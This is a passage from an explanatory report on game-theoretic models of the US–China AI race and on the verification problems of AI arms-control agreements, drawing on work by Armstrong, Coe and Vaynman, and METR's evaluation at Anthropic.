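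This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. China is in the same position, so both race and each gets 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. This outcome is also a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

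Now suppose both governments believe the danger is greater, and *c* is 3.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing against a restrained rival now yields 5 instead of 6, so neither side wants to break a joint slowdown. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing too. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. It has two equilibria, one where both countries hold back and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

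Abraham and colleagues assume that two racers create no more danger than one, and note that dropping this assumption would change the game. Suppose a single racer lowers everyone's payoff by 1, but two racers together lower it by 5.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each country wants to race only if the other gives way. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what, and if both commit to racing, they get the worst outcome in the table.

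Researchers don't agree on a single game to model rivalry over AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### Which beliefs lead to which game

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, racing against a restrained rival adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), or 2 in the example, to a country's expected reward. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this amount is larger than *c* and in an assurance game if it is smaller. A government will be in a prisoner's dilemma if it expects the winner to take nearly everything, thinks speed matters a great deal and sees little danger. The game is chicken only if governments believe that one reckless project is tolerable but a second would add more danger than the advantage is worth.

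A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how probable "doom", meaning that the winner loses control of its AI, must be for the race to become an assurance game. If doom is *d* times as bad as winning is good, the probability must exceed 1/(1 + *d*). The threshold is 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if nine times as bad, and 1% if 99 times as bad. Anyone who takes extinction seriously can therefore favour a mutual pause even if they think extinction is fairly unlikely. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

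A government may also not want to stop. The essay describes a "deadlock", in which a country that sees little danger and expects to win would rather race than join a pause. Trump's reluctance to give up American leadership could be an example. Trust would not help in that case, because the government would have to change its mind about the danger or the value of winning.

Rival countries are rarely equally capable, and the gap between them affects whether they race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing for safety has none. It measures the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable countries, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds.

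| Conditions | Racing is the only stable outcome if the cost is below | Pausing is the only stable outcome if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, capability largely decides the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the countries are in an assurance game. Both thresholds fall when defeat becomes less harmful or when it becomes more uncertain whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

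In an unequal race, however, the laggard may keep racing when the leader would prefer to pause. If the conditions are those in the first row, but the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both move at the same pace, the leader prefers to pause, even alone, once the cost exceeds about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It suggests that a cautious America could tempt a lagging China to race even if both governments agreed about the danger.

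Roussel and colleagues think mutual restraint is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These show that concern has spread, but they are weak evidence of how Trump or Xi would weigh the risk of a catastrophe against a lead in AI.

### The security dilemma and its remedies

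Rivals can race without hostile intentions. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined how states that want only to be safe can threaten each other. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees the weapons as a threat and arms too, and both may end up less secure. Abraham and colleagues explain that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

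It is hard to tell whether an AI is meant for defense or attack, since a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They point out that a congressional commission recommended in 2024 acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, and they quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who heard this could reasonably conclude that China had to race too. Their view of China could be wrong, and Washington would be taking a risk by relying on it.

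The remedy depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back, so an agreement needs enforcement. In the first table, a penalty of 1.5 for racing would cut the payoff from racing alone from 7 to 5.5, below the 6 from mutual restraint. The countries would then be in an assurance game. A penalty above 2 would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.

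An assurance game needs reassurance instead. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, it should hold back too when

*q* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*

With *c* at 3, as in the second table, the United States has to be at least 67% confident. If *c* were 10, it would need to be only 20% confident. Inspections can provide this confidence without any threat of punishment, and they don't need to be close to perfect if both sides think a race would be disastrous.

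A government that misjudges which game it is in can choose a policy that backfires. If the countries are in an assurance game, threats and military preparations meant as enforcement may convince the rival that a race has begun. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a government that offers only reassurance gives the other an incentive to take advantage. Reassurance also fails in chicken, because a country that is sure its rival will give way has a strong incentive to race.

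Meeting the same rival repeatedly can help sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish cheating in the next round. This works if the players care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Suppose both countries hold back until one cheats, after which both race. Using the first table and ignoring any profits along the way, cheating is worth 7 if AGI arrives before the other side responds and 5 if it doesn't, compared with 6 for continued restraint. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 50%. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI is distant, though this assumes the other side notices the cheating by the next round.

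### Racing to the precipice

The models so far give each country a choice between two speeds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team decide exactly how much safety to sacrifice. Their model has five parts:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
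- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When *µ* and *e* are both 1 and neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Each extra win is worth 0.5, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team benefits from changing its safety level. The chance of disaster is 50%, although both teams would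 have had the same chance of winning if both had chosen complete safety.

In general, teams without this information choose a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up, divided by *e*, again up to 1. When *e* is 1, a leader with a capability of 0.8 and a rival at 0.6 would choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

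| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *µ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger falls when enmity is lower and when skill matters more. More teams usually increase it, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

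Surprisingly, ignorance is always safest in this model, because teams that learn where they stand can better judge when cutting corners will help them. This is weaker evidence against inspections than it seems, since the teams in the model have no way to agree on restraint. Inspectors under a treaty would also report whether a rival was complying, which is different from telling each side how close the race is.

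### What changes with luck and time

Armstrong and colleagues let the highest score win every time, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

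More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing both sides' capabilities is safer than letting each side know only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. When capabilities are public, rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and abandon safety to win. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, as it does in frontier research, which considerably weakens the case for secrecy.

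A mistaken estimate of a rival can also drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that fear of a German atomic bomb helped push the American project forward despite worries about its safety. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models rival states that can use a dangerous technology now or wait until they learn how to make it safer. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. When they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles on the risky technology, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. A closer race can therefore be less dangerous. American chip controls, for example, could make a hostile and capable China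 more reckless or leave it too far behind to gamble, depending on how large the gap becomes.

In this model, safety research can also reduce the total risk less than expected, or even raise it. If neither side is using the riskiest version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer may lead one of them to use it.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. Supporters of a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they imply three dangers.

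The first danger is war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States could try to hide its project, but a project of the necessary scale is unlikely to stay secret. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

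They also expect a race to make loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up. Such fast improvement would also leave researchers the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. And an AI that could defeat any foreign army would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over their own country, which would threaten the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

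Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. Even a state that cares only about its own survival should prefer mutual restraint, and it has no reason to break an agreement if it trusts the other side to keep it.

Whether a country races can depend on how much it trusts its rival to stop. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse that decision.

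The best reply comes from people who doubt that any agreement could stop a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable" because breakout is too easy and the prize too great. The commentator Hunter Ash points out that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each can retaliate if the other attacks. A country that has held back on AI would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a superintelligence and controlled it, so the rival would win.

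Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that this is wrong if doom is much worse than winning is good, because a country's temptation to break a mutual pause doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. But the worse losing would be, the more confident the country must be that its rival will pause too. Suppose the probability of doom is 20%, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is as bad as doom, it should be at least 80% confident. Ash's reply therefore doesn't restore the prisoner's dilemma, but it is a strong argument that verification must be reliable.

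The assumptions are also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erode any lead. If they are right, both the prize and the danger of preventive war are smaller than Katzke and Futerman assume. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to take precautions.

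The historical evidence on arms races and war is mixed. Early studies reviewed by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rapid arming and war went together, but later work found this only for some kinds of arms race. One study found no such link for nuclear build-ups or for races between bitter rivals, the cases most like an AI race.

### Companies are in a race too

The same games describe competition between companies. During the July 2026 debate, Axios called that competition a prisoner's dilemma. It also reported that Altman had described pacing as "in everyone's interest" and said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

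Altman's remarks fit an assurance game equally well. The two games differ in whether OpenAI would keep to a slower pace if it were certain its competitors were doing so. Support for a petition doesn't show which game OpenAI is in, because a company in either one could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone.

The uncertainty matters less for American companies than for states, because the US government can write such a rule, demand records, send inspectors and impose fines larger than the gain from racing. No authority can do the same to the United States and China. A state may also require much more assurance than a company before it slows down, because it may fear for its independence, while a company that loses the race may lose its investors' money.

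A domestic rule would not settle the international race either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that slows its own companies while a follower keeps racing. Some rules, such as a monthly limit on risk or a ban on using the newest models for AI research, reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance for the world. Both slow the leader late in the process, when AI is already very capable and the follower can draw level. Requiring companies to reserve computing power for customers spreads the delay more evenly. These results come from an illustrative scenario, so they show that a domestic rule can backfire, but not how likely that is.

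Companies can also use the race with foreign rivals as an argument at home. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who in August 2026 stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Washington could stop the race between American companies, but fear of China gives it a reason not to.

### What the models assume

These models show what follows from a set of beliefs, but they do not establish what American and Chinese leaders believe. The payoffs are illustrative, not measured. Even the 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues use is a judgement based on surveys of researchers.

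These models rest on simplifying assumptions that could change the answer. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops AGI and that being first is an advantage. If the second country could easily copy the first, there would be less to gain from racing. They also assume that speed improves a country's chances, but an accident caused by haste might turn the public against AI and slow the country down. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions affect safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too and find that the more they matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

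Most of the models also treat a country as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government faces an election every four years and may choose the policy that helps it win, even if another would be better for the country.

The assumption that both sides see the same danger may matter most. Suppose American leaders see the payoffs in the first table, where racing is always best, while Chinese leaders see those in the second. The United States will race whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but against a racing rival it gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it races too. One government that sees little danger is enough to start a race, and reassurance from the other will not stop it.

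## Why can inspection itself make an agreement less attractive?

Inspections can reassure a government that its rival isn't racing in secret, but they also let foreign officials into sensitive sites. The *transparency-security trade-off* is the conflict between revealing enough to prove compliance and revealing so much that the rival gains an advantage. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are so rare, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. An explanation must also account for why states so often refuse inspections.

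### When no level of inspection is acceptable

The model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that wants to prevent this. In each round, the second state either proposes how to divide what they are disputing or stops bargaining and starts a war or an arms race. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to pay for a secret weapons programme, which has some chance of succeeding that round. Inspectors make the programme easier to detect, but what they see may also help the second state in a conflict.

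An agreement has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it doesn't pay. They must also not learn so much that their own government would rather attack or out-arm the inspected state than keep the agreement. Leaving out a small adjustment for time, cheating doesn't pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect one that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the value an agreement saves by avoiding a conflict, *G* is what the new weapons would gain the cheater, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

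An invented example shows how the two requirements can clash. Suppose the states are dividing something worth 100. A conflict would leave the inspecting state with 70 and the other state with 20, and would destroy 10. A secret programme costs 1, has a 10% chance of succeeding each round, and would raise the other state's share to 80 if it succeeded. Each round counts for 1% less than the one before, and the inspecting state detects nothing without inspections.

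Inspections that detected every secret programme would also add the amount in the first column to the inspecting state's 70 and subtract it from the other state's 20. Less thorough inspections would shift a proportionally smaller amount. The rest of the table follows from Coe and Vaynman's formulas.

| Advantage in a conflict from full access | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe | Is an agreement possible? |
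|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 100% | yes |
| 6 | 48% | 83% | yes |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | barely |
| 20 | 57% | 25% | no |

In the last row, any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also expose too much. In the first row, inspectors learn nothing militarily useful. Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is always possible in such cases, however tempting it is to cheat.

Faster cheating makes both requirements harder to meet. If the secret programme in the second row had a 15% chance of succeeding each round, inspectors would need to detect 85% of attempts but could safely detect only about a third.

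In the model, enough access can make detection certain. That assumption is plausible for a large declared data centre, but much less so for algorithm research that fits on eight chips, since inspectors would have to be free to search almost any building.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three settings whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

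Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him personally. He had good reason to fear inspections, because the United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

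Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, but the case shows that a state with no forbidden weapons can look as if it has them. Similarly, a government that kept inspectors out of a classified data centre might be hiding a forbidden training run, or it might only be protecting other secret work there.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington and London, without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor them. Land and air forces were harder to check because countries could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use. Inspectors could have checked these forces, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused inspections. It feared that inspectors would discover how small its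 stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of protection.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to find out might also spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

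The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not reliably count them. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed inspecting only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing details of other missiles. The Soviet leadership also concluded that its generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power.

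Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both governments knew that the inspections might miss some violations, but judged that they would catch enough.

Long-range missiles were easier to limit. Talks on freezing their numbers failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed limits in SALT I in 1972 without on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), think the missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos but still launched its space rockets from well-known sites.

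### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe sort military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. When the uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection reveals more about everything else that depends on it. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies they studied.

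| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology and satellites today: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The one agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

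Chemical weapons are a less extreme case, because they have few military uses but the industry that produces them is involved in most of the economy. During the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. No member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to demand one when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, and propose that unusual computing activity trigger AI inspections automatically. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the suspected violator would itself be a great power, so automatic triggers would be even more useful.

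Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, with any difference hidden in its code, and expect both armies and companies to use it for many purposes. They call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable" and suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead. For example, governments could require humans to approve major military operations, a rule that Trump and Xi reportedly discussed in Shenzhen.

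This placement is too pessimistic for limits on large training runs. Vaynman and Volpe were asking about military uses of AI, whereas a compute threshold applies to any model, regardless of who trains it or why. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was a weapon. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles in the 1930s, which would have been much easier to check than a ban on military vehicles alone. But the powers would have lost the economic value of cars and lorries, just as a general limit on training would give up some of the civilian benefits of AI.

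Vaynman and Volpe's evidence also doesn't cover chips directly, because they left out components and the means of production. Daley places AI computing between missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster is fairly easy to find, but it may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. Inspectors checking a training run there might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

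Large training runs therefore resemble warships, which are fairly easy to recognise but risky to inspect closely. Small-scale research on algorithms belongs with biotechnology.

A technology can also move from one category to another. Satellites did so in the 1970s, when a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed three times. Algorithmic progress could move AI in the same direction by making ordinary-looking clusters powerful enough for dangerous training.

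### How much inspection is enough?

The danger of a weapon only partly explains how strictly governments check it. In *Trust but Quantify* (April 2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues compared 31 agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, Sweden. They gave each a score from 0 to 100 based on factors such as how much access inspectors had, whether states could refuse an inspection, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks covered.

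| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.7 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |

Agreements covering high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those covering low-risk ones, though there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that the two superpowers had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar power to get them. This is mildly encouraging for a deal that starts with only the United States and China. But the scores depend on weights that the researchers chose. They also cover only agreements that states reached, so they cannot show how often fear of inspection prevented one.

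New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, despite its good inspection rules. It allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) attributes failures like this to opposing aims, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order. The INF Treaty and START I are strong evidence against such a sweeping claim, since Washington and Moscow had opposing aims for most of the Cold War. But Trachtenberg is right that aims matter, and Daley agrees that verification cannot create a shared interest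 in restraint.

Domestic opponents can also exploit any remaining uncertainty. During the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion, though nobody knew how practical this was. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect. Some objections will expose real flaws, while others will come from people who would reject any agreement.

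### An evaluator inside Anthropic

AI companies already face a version of the trade-off. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead begun to give outside evaluators employee-like access and let them publish their conclusions.

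The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

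METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose where the redactions affected its findings, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evaluators had seen the redacted evidence, so the redactions limited what everyone else could check.

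This access was valuable because the public report did not show how close AI was to doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

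A treaty would be a much harder test. Anthropic and METR are both American, and Anthropic invited METR in and kept the right to redact. OpenAI promised similar access in September, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its November agreements with four assessors fall short. If companies are this careful about helping commercial competitors, Washington and Beijing will probably be even more careful about helping each other. Each would also have less reason to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

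### Could inspectors report compliance and nothing else?

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could have full access but report only whether a state was complying, which would in principle remove the trade-off. The sensor under the INF Treaty came close to this arrangement for missiles. Harack and colleagues describe something similar for AI, a neutral data centre where only test results would leave the building.

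Both governments would have to trust that the third party was impartial and that the rival could not penetrate it. The CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq gives them reason for doubt. Attackers already target AI evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public AI models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An inspectorate that held both countries' AI secrets would attract far more capable attackers.

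Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if inspectors ask enough questions. Suppose inspectors could choose any amount of computation and ask whether a training run had used more. Each answer could halve the range of possibilities, so twenty answers could identify one value from about a million. Fixing the threshold in advance would prevent this, because inspectors who could ask only whether each run was below 10^24 FLOP would learn little more than whether the country was complying.

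Daley wants agreements to require "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. A government must also worry about what future AI could infer from records that seem harmless now. If it provides less data for that reason, the other side will be less certain that it is complying and may demand more access. Better AI tools can therefore help inspectors detect violations and still make an agreement harder to reach.

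A yes-or-no report works only when the question has a clear answer. METR's estimate of how much progress on one capability score had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the data. Answering "yes" to whether the pace had doubled would have hidden that uncertainty. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so the evidence should be public. Yes-or-no reports are therefore much better suited to limits on chips or training compute than to limits on dangerous capabilities. But algorithmic progress steadily weakens limits on chips and compute.

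They would also help mainly at declared facilities. To look for hidden chips, inspectors would have to enter buildings that a government had not offered to show, including military ones, and could learn something useful just by walking in. The Iran nuclear deal avoided this problem by leaving out military bases where work on a bomb might have taken place. An AI agreement could make the same compromise, but the United States and China would then have to rely on their own spies and satellites to watch the places where a secret project would be safest.

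## When would a secret breakout pay, and how much monitoring would deter it?

Inspectors will not find every secret project, but an agreement can still hold if monitoring makes cheating too risky to be worthwhile. How much monitoring that takes depends on what a government would gain from a breakout, what it would lose if its rival found out, and how long the rival would have to respond.

### Promises that a state will later want to break

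A *commitment problem* arises when a party cannot bind itself now to keep a promise it will later have reason to break. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace, even though each knows exactly what the other wants. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate later.

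States can face the same problem when attacking first is a large advantage. Suppose country A would have an 80% chance of winning a war if it attacked first, but only a 30% chance if country B did. Each side would also lose the equivalent of 15% of the disputed prize by fighting. A expects 65% of the prize from attacking first (80 minus 15), so it will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. B would have a 70% chance of winning if it attacked first, so it expects 55% (70 minus 15). Together they would need 120% of the prize to keep the peace, so no division satisfies both. A secret AI project could create a similar temptation if the first country to build a superintelligence could disarm the other.

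Fearon doubts that this temptation often causes wars by itself, and thinks shifts in power matter more. A country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Before 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise Austria and Germany that it would behave modestly in the Balkans once its army had grown. Nobody would have believed it, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy and Austria would have had to accept it. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism lies behind all of Fearon's examples. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to develop superintelligence.

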